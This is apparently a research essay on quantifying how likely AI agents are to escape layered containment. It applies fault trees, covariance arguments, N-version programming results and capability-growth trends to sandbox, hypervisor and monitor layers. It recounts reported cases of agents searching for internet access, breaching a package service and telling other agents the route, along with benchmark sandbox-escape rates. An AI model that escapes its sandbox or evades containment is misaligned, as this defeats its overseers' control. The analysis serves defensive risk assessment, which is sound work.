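This result was almost guaranteed. In every equation, a weaker control raises the probability of its stage, and a 25% change can't make a positive coefficient negative. Layered controls are at least as strong as those in the other configurations in every respect, so only random noise in the simulation could have ranked them below first. The size of the benefit did vary, with reductions from 73.9% to 98.3%.

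Changing the model's structure has a larger effect. Suppose the model included a package service that caused an incident in 1% of runs, regardless of the other controls. The incident rate would rise to about 3.5% with weak controls and 1.3% with layered ones. Layered controls would then reduce incidents by about 63%, which is outside the range Ozer and colleagues found across all 300 sets of coefficients. They acknowledge a similar problem, which is that one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, credentials and monitoring together.

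### Rates borrowed from other systems

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) is a second paper that seems to offer a formula for layered protection. It is a position paper whose running example is a robot in a care home. Its three layers check whether an agent's plan follows the user's wishes and the rules, whether the agent may act in its surroundings, and whether its movements stay safe.

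Bensalem and colleagues give the robot's three layers success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The robot is safe only if all three checks work, so the failures belong under an OR gate. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 21%. In a containment stack, an attacker would have to defeat all three layers, so the failures would belong under an AND gate. With the same failure rates and independent layers, the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.04%, which is more than 500 times lower.

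Dependence also has opposite effects in the two designs. If failures tend to coincide but each layer fails as often as before, escapes from the containment stack become more likely, while the robot has fewer unsafe runs because more of its failures fall in the same runs.

The three success rates come from unrelated work. For the first layer, Bensalem and colleagues cite one tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules in web tasks and another that prevented every hazard in tests with robots, and they choose 0.95. For the second, they cite language models that missed 12.24% of ordinary off-topic requests, and assume that a purpose-built checker would do slightly better. The models missed 70.72% of requests that were disguised. Using that miss rate for the second layer would lower the product of the three success rates from 0.787 to about 0.26. The 0.92 for the third layer is a judgement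 based on robot experiments in which safety violations fell "substantially".

Bensalem and colleagues call the estimates illustrative and say that their formulas are not ready to certify real systems. The example is also inconsistent, because two formulas that the paper describes as exact give different probabilities that the same robot is safe, 0.826 and 0.857. The first formula uses the rates at which layers fail together, the second uses conditional success rates, and the values chosen for them are incompatible. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of cases, as the first formula assumes, the second layer's conditional success rate is 0.916, not the 0.94 used in the second formula.

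Another formula, which the paper presents as a lower bound on safety, is an upper bound. It gives 0.830, higher than the supposedly exact 0.826. Filling in a fault tree with plausible numbers from different sources can easily produce such conflicts, which are hard to see in the final percentage.

### Whether fault trees suit deliberate attacks

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment, which includes fault trees, for accidents. Critics doubt that it works when someone chooses which failure to cause.

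Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a formula that US authorities used to prioritise protection against terrorism. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm it does. For a contained agent, threat corresponds roughly to its propensity to attempt escape, and vulnerability to the probability that an attempt succeeds.

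Cox argues that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and that a defender can't use the scores to decide how best to divide resources. The objection about correlations clearly applies to AI agents, which may try to escape mostly when they notice an easy gap. Cox also rejects assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions. He prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

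*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a standard assessment recommends the wrong defence. An attacker can attempt plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths from a successful attack from 1 million to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000. A standard assessment predicts that the attacker will choose B, so it recommends protecting against B.

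But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. It then chooses B with 60% probability and A with 40%. Protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The defender estimated A and B correctly but wrongly predicted what the attacker would do.

A containment fault tree can avoid part of this problem, because the engineer doesn't have to predict which route the attacker will choose. The engineer can assign each route a probability of being open to the specified attacker, and assume that the attacker will find any open route. In the example, an OR gate gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72%. That is also the chance of a successful attack when Brown and Cox let the attacker investigate both plans first. The assumption is reasonable and somewhat cautious for an agent that can try many routes with little effort.

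The probabilities in the tree may change when the defender changes the stack. Suppose an engineer estimates the breach probability of a virtual machine from runs in which agents spent most of their effort on a package service that was easier to breach. If the operator then removes the service, the agents can spend all their tokens on the virtual machine, and the old estimate will be too low. A standard tree assigns fixed probabilities to its basic events, so the engineer would have to rerun the tests after each major change.

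The US National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using probabilistic risk assessment to design security for the nuclear weapons complex "at this time", mainly because analysts had no comprehensive basis for defining a creative adversary's strategies or their chances of success. It still recommended some of the method's tools to help security staff understand weaknesses. The National Academies' earlier *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) was more favourable, calling risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable" framework. That is a weaker claim than recommending that analysts multiply the three, and the review cited Cox on mistakes that can invalidate results.

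The National Research Council's objection is weaker for AI agents in one respect, because testers can run an agent against a copy of a barrier thousands of times, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. It still applies to strategies that no tested agent has used and to future agents.

Supporters of quantification argue that the alternatives have the same gaps but make them harder to see. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes that qualitative methods do not treat dependencies between risk factors systematically, and recommends calculating probabilities from a complete set of known failure scenarios. Including only known scenarios is a serious limitation for a containment stack because it leaves out zero-days.

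The nuclear reactor study WASH-1400 met intense criticism in 1975, and the NRC partly rejected its findings in 1979. The forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argues that the study was still useful because it made safety claims auditable by letting reviewers challenge specific data and assumptions. Reviewers can audit Ozer and colleagues' model in the same way because its equations are public. For example, they can see that the model gives perfect isolation a 29% failure rate.

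*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a procedure for such work. Assessors search systematically for hazards, trace chains of causes forwards and backwards, and record their uncertainty and the reasons for their estimates. A workbook guides them through the process. The project's page, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, covers harm to society from misuse, loss of control and other causes, which is a much broader subject than the strength of a sandbox. The framework could help an engineer draw a more complete tree and explain its numbers, but it can't replace tests as evidence that a particular container has a breach probability of 0.05 rather than 0.5.

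Adversarial risk analysis is an attempt to answer Cox's objection within probability theory. As Ozer and colleagues describe it, the analyst estimates a strategic opponent's beliefs and goals and derives the probabilities of its actions from them. They regard their own model as a simplified version with fixed probabilities, and suggest a full analysis as a next step. The method would be difficult to apply to AI agents because their goals are hard to state. In Anthropic's Siren tests, a few sentences of instructions greatly changed how often the same models left the same sandboxes. An analyst might do better to measure what an agent does under several sets of instructions than to assign it one set of goals.

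### Finding shared parts without probabilities

Engineers can use a fault tree to find single points of failure even if they don't trust any of its numbers. For each layer, they list everything it depends on, including its kernel, administrator accounts, configuration tools, update servers and any service that agents may contact. Then they simplify the tree, as in the example of the administration tool, and look for minimal cut sets with only one member. Each of these sets identifies a component whose compromise alone is enough for an escape.

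A National Research Council committee recommended something similar for nuclear sites. It named the interactions and dependencies among security measures as a key shortcoming, and called for an analysis of the whole system to describe them. Before July 2026, nobody at OpenAI could have assigned a well-founded probability to an unknown flaw in the package service. But the service's position in the network was known, so a fault tree drawn from the network plan could have shown it as a possible way around the other controls.

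An operator who finds such a component can remove it, put another barrier behind it or accept the risk. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment, which deletes the basic event from the tree. It also called for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, which in a tree means AND gates whose inputs share no basic events.

A tree drawn for one run can also miss connections between runs. OpenAI's agents used the compromised package service both to get out and to tell other agents about the route. To include such connections, the engineer would have to define the top event for the whole group of agents, as "at least one agent gets out".

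## Why layer probabilities do not multiply

The attacker's capability affects every layer, but a standard fault tree leaves it out. If an operator doesn't know how capable the attacker is, that uncertainty alone makes the product of the layer probabilities wrong, even when the layers share no components.

### The covariance term

With effort held fixed, an attacker with capability c breaches the first of two layers with probability p1(c) and the second with probability p2(c). If we assume that the two breaches are independent for any given c, the attacker gets through both layers with probability p1(c) × p2(c). This assumption favours the defender, because it means that breaching the first layer does not help the attacker breach the second.

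Since the operator doesn't know c, the chance of getting through both layers is an average over the values c might have. With E for that average,

P(both) = E[p1(c) × p2(c)] = E[p1(c)] × E[p2(c)] + Cov(p1(c), p2(c))

E[p1(c)] and E[p2(c)] are the average breach rates that tests against a mixed group of attackers would give for each layer, and their product is the simple estimate. The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two breach rates vary together. It is positive if attackers who do better than average against one layer also tend to do so against the other. This happens if both rates rise with capability, and the simple product is then too low.

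Both rates plausibly tend to rise with capability. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 against both the containers in SandboxEscapeBench and the V8 sandbox in ExploitBench, but two models are not much evidence.

The covariance disappears if the operator knows c, because there is then nothing to average over. An operator with separate results for each attacker can therefore multiply the layers' rates for each attacker and then average the products. An operator who has only each layer's average over all attackers cannot recover the covariance.

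### Two kinds of attacker

Suppose 90% of possible attackers are weak and breach any layer with probability 0.001. The other 10% are strong and breach any layer with probability 0.9. A test against the whole mixture gives every layer the same figure:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0909

Multiplying the escape probabilities of three such layers gives 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,300. But weak attackers almost never get through all three, while strong attackers do so with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Since a tenth of attackers are strong, the true probability is about 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.0729, or 1 in 14, which is about 97 times the multiplied figure.

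| Number of layers | Simple product | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0909 | 0.0909 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 0.0810 |
| 3 | 0.00075 | 0.0729 |
| 10 | 0.00000000004 | 0.035 |

The difference arises because the first layer stops nearly all the weak attackers, so the later layers face mostly strong ones and stop only about one in ten. Of 1,000 attackers, 90 strong ones and about one weak one get past the first layer. By Bayes' rule, an attacker who gets past it is strong with probability 0.09 / 0.0909, or 99%. The second layer then fails 89% of the time, although it failed only 9% of the time in testing, and the third fails 90% of the time. The chain rule gives 0.0909 × 0.891 × 0.900, which is again 0.0729.

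If strong attackers are rarer, the true probability falls but the product becomes a worse estimate of it. With 1% strong attackers instead of 10%, each layer has a breach probability of about 0.01. The product for three layers is 0.000001, but the true probability is 0.0073, about 7,300 times higher. The product's relative error can therefore be larger for a stack whose layers all test well than for one with mediocre layers.

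The arithmetic is the same whether the 10% is the share of many different attackers that are strong or the operator's degree of belief that the one model in the sandbox is strong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to build a reliable system from several less reliable programs. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

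*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random tests and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million.

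Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer in 99% of tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with a test statistic of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed at the 99% level.

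Their failure counts also allow a comparison for particular pairs of programs from different universities. The table shows four of them.

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 22 | 52 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |

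Program 20 failed in every test in which program 8 failed. A system that went wrong only when both failed would have been no more reliable than program 8 alone. But programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently. No single correction factor, like the β in the beta-factor model, would fit both pairs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more of the programs. For example, four programmers independently assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when the computer rounds its results. The teams that build a container and a hypervisor could likewise overlook the same kind of flaw without sharing any code.

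The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments also found dependent failures. According to the same review, diversity still helped. Systems of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, though some of these systems were less reliable than some single programs.

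### Inputs that are hard for every program

The mathematics behind these results was already available in 1985. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the share of all programs that might be written for a task that would fail on input x. It measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on a given x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this becomes

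P(both fail) = E[θ(x)]² + Var(θ(x))

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs fail together more often than the product predicts, even though the teams worked independently. This is the covariance formula for two layers with the same breach rate. Layers correspond to programs and attackers to inputs, so a strong attacker is like an input that nearly every program gets wrong. In the two-attacker example, the square of the average is 0.008 and the variance is 0.073.

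Eckhardt and Lee stress that a low average failure rate does not imply independence, because the error from assuming independence depends on how much the difficulty varies. They illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, a negligible difference. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with much more variation, where 99% of inputs are easy for every program and a few are hard for most. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, and two programs fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.000034 that independence implies.

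Adding programs also helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a vote among five programs is about a hundred times less likely to fail than a single program, while the independence formula gives a factor of more than a hundred thousand. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to guess how difficulty varied because nobody had measured it, so the example indicates only how large the error could be.

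Engineers also can't use the model to calculate the correction for a particular system, because estimating θ(x) would take many independently written programs and estimating p(c) for every c would take many attackers of known capability. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the combined system itself.

Testing cannot easily justify the independence assumption either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish it when failure rates are extremely low. Suppose two layers each have a breach probability of 1 in 1,000, and an operator wants to show that the pair's breach probability is 1 in a million. By the rule of three, that takes about three million attempts on the pair without a breach. Those attempts would measure the pair directly,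 so the operator would no longer need to multiply the layer probabilities.

### Layers that are hard in different ways

Covariance can also be negative, which makes the simple product too high. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the Eckhardt and Lee model to teams that must use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

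Suppose the first layer of a containment stack is a hypervisor and the second is a human who must approve any new credential. Suppose also that half of the possible attackers are good at finding software flaws and the other half at talking people into granting access.

| Attacker | Breaches the hypervisor | Gets the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Software specialist | 20% | 1% |
| Persuasion specialist | 1% | 20% |
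| Average | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Multiplying the two layers' escape probabilities gives 1.1%. But each kind of attacker gets through both layers with probability 0.2 × 0.01, so the true figure is 0.2%, less than a fifth of the product.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same formula to deliberate attacks. In their example, a network has two intrusion detectors, and the chance that both miss an attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across possible attacks. They distinguish three ways to make defences differ. Designers can keep the defences separate, for instance by using different teams and machines, but then the best they can hope for is independence. They can force differences, such as different algorithms, without knowing which attacks each defence will stop. Or they can tailor each defence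 to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others, which gives the best chance of a negative covariance.

Tailoring works only if attackers have different strengths. An agent that was good at both software and persuasion, with a 20% chance against each layer in the table, would get through both 4% of the time, which is 20 times the figure for the specialists. A general-purpose model may well be such an agent, so an operator who claims a negative covariance should be able to show results for the same models against both layers.

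### What a breach gives the attacker

So far, we have assumed that the layers are independent for any one attacker. That assumption fails if breaching the first layer gives the attacker access or information that helps them breach the second.

Suppose an agent of known capability breaches a container in 10% of attempts, and breaches the virtual machine around it in 2% of attempts when testers place it there directly. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.2% chance of breaching both. But in 30% of the container's breaches, the agent finds an administrator's token that opens the virtual machine. Its chance of breaching the virtual machine after the container is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 31.4%, so it gets through both layers 3.1% of the time, almost 16 times the product. Even testers who knew the agent's capability exactly would have missed this unless they gave the agent whatever a breached container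 contains.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a more extreme case, in which an attacker takes over one of several redundant servers and uses it to corrupt the whole set. Each extra server then gives the attacker another way in, so the redundancy makes the system weaker.

They also quote a definition from the security literature in which two protections are independent if breaking one gives no information that makes the other easier to break. A stack could satisfy this definition and still have a large covariance. In the two-attacker example, breaking one layer gives no information that helps break another, yet multiplying the probabilities for three layers gives a result 97 times too low.

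A breach can also make the next layer harder to breach. It may trigger an alarm, or it may crash the sandbox, as many attacks did on SandboxEscapeBench. It also uses up part of the agent's token budget. If testers allowed 100 million tokens for each layer, but a real agent has 100 million for the whole stack, the agent reaches the second layer with fewer than the testers assumed. These effects lower the true probability of escape, but an operator would have to test the layers in sequence to find out whether they outweigh the advantages of a breach.

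### Choosing the weakest route

Multiplication also amplifies errors in each layer's estimate. One such error arises when a test averages over routes but a real attacker chooses among them.

Suppose each layer has five routes through it. Four succeed with probability 0.001 and the fifth with probability 0.2. Testers who spread their attempts evenly over the routes will measure a breach rate of 0.0408. An attacker who knows which route is most likely to succeed will breach the layer with probability 0.2, about five times the measured rate. Multiplying the measured rates therefore understates this attacker's chance of breaching two layers by a factor of 24, and three layers by a factor of 118. Testers can avoid the error by reporting each route separately and using the highest rate, provided their list of routes is complete.

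OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and target each one's weakest point, so a sufficiently capable adversary may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. In that case, one very strong layer would be better than many ordinary ones.

In the two-attacker example, multiplying the layer probabilities would lead an operator to the wrong choice. Suppose the operator can deploy either three ordinary layers or one hardened layer that strong attackers breach with probability 0.05 instead of 0.9. The hardened layer has an average breach probability of 0.0059. Multiplying the ordinary layers' averages gives 0.00075, which makes them look about eight times safer than the hardened layer. Their true combined breach probability is 0.0729, about 12 times that of the hardened layer. It would take 27 ordinary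 layers to match the hardened one.

A commenter on OscarD's post objected that safety engineers don't choose between more barriers and stronger ones, but add a second barrier because even a very good one may fail. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice. Both points are reasonable. A second layer is worth having if strong attackers also find it difficult, or if it delays them long enough for somebody to notice. It adds little protection if they get through it nine times in ten and nobody is watching.

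### Surveys of shared failures

Engineers could try to map the dependence between layers before relying on a stack. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) does this for alignment techniques, which are meant to make a model behave safely in the first place.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective: Independent Safety Mechanisms or Shared Failures?* checks seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Examples include AI systems colluding with each other and answers being as hard to judge as to produce. Three of the techniques train a model, one on human feedback, one on another AI's feedback, and one on a weaker model's answers. All three share five failure modes, and the last two also share a sixth.

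Dung and Mai find a better match between debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which reads and changes a model's internal activity. They conclude that the pair would prevent almost all the failure modes. But their table shows that both can fail if the model generalises dangerously from its training, a problem that six of the seven techniques share.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it gives no probabilities. A shared failure mode adds little to the covariance if the condition that triggers it almost never occurs, and one frequent condition can outweigh several rare ones. An engineer could draw up a similar table for containment layers, but would still have to estimate how likely each condition is and how likely each layer is to fail under it.

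A reader of Foom, a magazine that covered the paper, raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that an intelligent adversary can cause failures to coincide when they normally would not, so studying normal correlations is irrelevant. The article's author accepted the criticism.

When failures depend on circumstances, an attacker may be able to make them coincide even if they are statistically independent. Suppose a network filter fails under heavy load, which occurs 1% of the time, and a monitor is offline for maintenance 2% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.02% of the time, and a survey of past failures would find no correlation. But an attacker that can create heavy load can wait for the maintenance and do it then. Correlation still matters, because an attacker can't use a weakness that doesn't exist or that it lacks the skill to exploit. The chance that an attacker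 can exploit both layers therefore still depends on whether attackers who can exploit one tend to be able to exploit the other, which is what covariance measures.

### A bound that needs no independence

If every way out passes through every layer, an escape can't be more likely than the least likely of the breaches it requires, however the layers depend on each other:

P(escape) ≤ the smallest of P(B1), P(B2), P(B3)

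In the two-attacker example, the bound is 0.0909 and the true figure for three layers is 0.0729, so the bound is about 25% too high, whereas the product was 97 times too low. Programs 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment reach the bound exactly, because program 20 failed every time program 8 did. Without more information about how the layers depend on each other, an operator can't safely claim an escape probability below the bound.

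The bound is valid only if the figures describe the same attacker. If testers tried weak models on the network filter and strong ones on the container, the filter's lower figure would not bound a strong model's escape probability. The testing effort must also match the attacker's. Testers can allow the attacker's whole budget against each layer. The bound then holds however a real attacker divides its budget, since it can't spend more than the whole on any one layer.

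The attacker in the test also needs the access it would have after breaching the inner layers. The virtual machine with the stray token had an escape rate of 2% in its test, yet the agent got through both layers 3.1% of the time. A test that started with the contents of a breached container would have given 31.4% for the virtual machine, and the correct bound would have been the container's 10%.

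When the figures are upper bounds from failed attempts, picking the smallest introduces another error. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with three layers the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 15%. An operator who wants 95% confidence in the smallest bound can calculate each bound at 98.3% instead. The rule of three then becomes roughly a rule of four, and 500 failed attempts against each layer give a bound of 0.8% instead of 0.6%.

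When layers are hard in different ways, the bound can be far too cautious. The hypervisor and the human approver each had an average breach rate of 10.5%, so the bound is 10.5%, more than 50 times the true 0.2%. Littlewood and Strigini give a tighter bound that takes the smaller rate for each type of attack and then averages over the types. For the two kinds of specialist, this gives 1%, and because the smaller rate is 1% for both, the operator doesn't need to know how common each kind is. The calculation requires separate results for each type, but most of the published intrusion detector tests that Littlewood and Strigini looked at gave only averages.

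## How growing capability and effort change the estimate

Even the bound from the weakest assumption applies only to the attacker and the effort in the tests. Attackers improve and budgets grow, so a breach probability estimated this year may be far too low next year. To judge by how much, an engineer needs a formula for how the probability rises with effort and an estimate of how fast capability is growing.

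### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a machine by its failure rate per hour. Hours are a poor measure for security, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993). An engineer would then estimate how likely a system is to survive a given amount of attack effort, rather than 1,000 hours of operation.

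The simplest version assumes that every small unit of effort has the same chance of producing a breach, whatever happened before. Let h be the breach rate per unit of effort, and divide the effort e into n small pieces. Each piece has a breach chance of about h × e / n, so the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − h × e / n)^n. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches exp(−h × e), which gives

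p(e) = 1 − exp(−h(c) × e)

Reliability engineers call h the hazard rate. Here it depends on the layer and on the attacker's capability c. When h × e is small, the chance of a breach p is almost equal to h × e, so doubling the effort e roughly doubles p. The value of p is 1% when h × e is 0.01, 63% when it is 1, and over 99% when it is 5.

Littlewood and colleagues did not separate capability from effort. Their effort variable includes money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and ability, and anything the attacker learns by practising on another system. For AI agents, separating the two is more useful because an operator can change the model and the token budget independently.

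The formula covers only the first breach through a particular flaw. Once an attacker has found the flaw, many more breaches may follow with little extra effort.

### Experiments with student attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment that Littlewood and some of his co-authors helped to run to find out how effort relates to breaches. The target was a network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server that other people were using for their normal work. The experimenters planted no flaws. They wanted 10 to 15 attackers, and chose final-year master's students who worked with computers in their spare time. Each student had an ordinary user account and physical access to the workstations, but not to the file server. The experimenters picked students of similar skill because they did not know how to convert expertise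 into units of effort.

In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1996) proposed that an attack has three phases, drawing on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while experimenters continuously recorded the students' actions. Breaches are rare in the learning phase and owe more to luck than to deliberate action. They are considerably more likely in the standard attack phase, then become less likely again in the innovative attack phase.

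Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, found that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which fits the simple formula with a constant h. They concluded that traditional reliability methods might work for security.

This supports a constant rate in only one of the three phases, and only for students attacking an ordinary computer system in the 1990s. An AI agent that has learned about many published flaws during training may need little time to learn and could start close to the standard phase. But if the operator has patched every published flaw, standard attacks may all fail, leaving only innovative ones, which the finding of a constant rate doesn't cover.

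### When the rate changes during an attack

Littlewood and colleagues expected two opposing effects on the rate. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so the rate falls as those ideas run out. They also learn from their failures, which raises it. The two effects might roughly cancel out and leave a constant rate, but only experiments could show whether they do.

In password guessing, the success rate rises with each failed guess. If there are 1,000 possible passwords and the attacker never repeats a guess, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. After 500 failures, the next guess has a 1 in 500 chance, and after 999 failures, the next guess is certain to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a list of failed guesses has value even before a breach, since the attacker could sell it. Agents that share a message board can pass on such knowledge for free.

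The dates of the OpenAI incident also suggest a changing rate. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the agents began looking for a way onto the internet around April and had found one by late May. After OpenAI repaired the package service and restarted its evaluations on 7 July, agents were using a different flaw by the next day. The first search took weeks and the second at most about a day. That difference would be surprising if the agents had made the same effort every day at a constant rate. But nobody has published how much effort they made in either period, and they may have known about the second flaw before the repair.

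An attacker may also fail forever because there is no flaw to find. Littlewood and colleagues note that the chance of a breach may not reach 100% even with unlimited effort. Adding q, the probability that the layer contains a flaw this attacker could use, changes the formula to

p(e) = q(c) × [1 − exp(−h(c) × e)]

where h is now the breach rate if such a flaw exists. More effort can't raise p above q. Greater capability can, because a better attacker may be able to use flaws that a weaker one could not, and this raises q as well as h.

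A single constant rate also gives misleading results when an engineer fits it to an average over many weaknesses. In the first round of tests on SandboxEscapeBench, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of runs with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded in 84% with a budget of 100 million. The formula gives Mythos Preview a breach rate per token about 15 times lower than Opus 4.5's, even though Mythos Preview succeeded more often. This is partly because agents can use the easy weaknesses early in a run, so a larger budget helps only with the hard ones. Sandbox crashes also lowered Mythos Preview's success rate. An engineer would need a separate h for each type of weakness.

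### One layer a year later

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker with a fixed amount of effort has a 1% chance of breaching a layer today, so h × e is about 0.01, and that h doubles every 4.7 months. After a year, h is 2^(12/4.7), or 5.87, times as high, so h × e is 0.059 and the breach probability is 5.7%. If the attacker also spends ten times as much effort, h × e is 0.59 and the probability is 45%.

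The table compares this with slower growth. The last column multiplies the probabilities of three such layers, assuming that they are independent and that the attacker can spend ten times the original effort on each.

| How often h doubles | One layer, same effort | One layer, ten times the effort | Three layers, ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0% | 9.6% | 0.09% |
| Every 8 months | 2.8% | 25% | 1.5% |
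| Every 4.7 months | 5.7% | 45% | 8.9% |

Today, the product for the three layers is 1 in a million. A year later it is about 9%, nearly 90,000 times higher. It rises this much because the same growth affects every layer. While the probabilities are small, doubling h multiplies the product by eight. Positive covariance between the layers would make an escape even more likely.

The possibility that a layer has no usable flaw lowers these figures. If each layer starts at the same 1% but has only a 30% chance (q) of containing a usable flaw, the final probabilities are 26% for one layer and 1.7% for three. This calculation keeps q fixed, although greater capability might raise it.

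Growth also raises the estimate for a whole year of use. An attacker with a steady 1% chance of a breach each month has an 11% chance over twelve months. If h starts at 1% a month and doubles every 4.7 months, the chance over the year is 28%.

### From task length to breach rate

The 4.7 months in the example is an estimate from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), but it is not an estimate of h. The paper tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

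In November 2025, AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If h grew at those rates, the illustrative figure for three layers would be between 7% and 15%.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more in every run, which left AISI with no harder tasks to measure it on. AISI doesn't know whether these results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. For software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

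Capability can change between versions that share a model name. AISI also tests models on simulated attacks against small, undefended company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. An operator who identifies the attacker only as "Mythos Preview" has therefore not fully specified c.

There is no measured conversion between task length and h, so a doubling of task length does not mean that h doubles. The effect on h depends partly on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that breaching a layer is like a long task on which a model succeeds 1% of the time. If the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, a model with twice the time horizon has twice the odds on the same task. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the success rate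 then rises from 1% to 5.6% after a year. If the odds instead fall to a quarter each time the task length doubles, it rises to 26%. AISI's tasks were too short to show how quickly the newest models' success rates fall, and they did not include active defences, which a real containment stack may have.

SandboxEscapeBench measures breaches directly. The number of tasks that the best model solved at least once rose from 10 to all 18 in less than five months, between Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Marchand and colleagues contrast this with Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises on which scores took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. But Mythos Preview had a larger token budget, so the results can't show how fast h grew. A saturated benchmark also can't measure how far a model's ability exceeds what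 the tasks require.

### How retries add up

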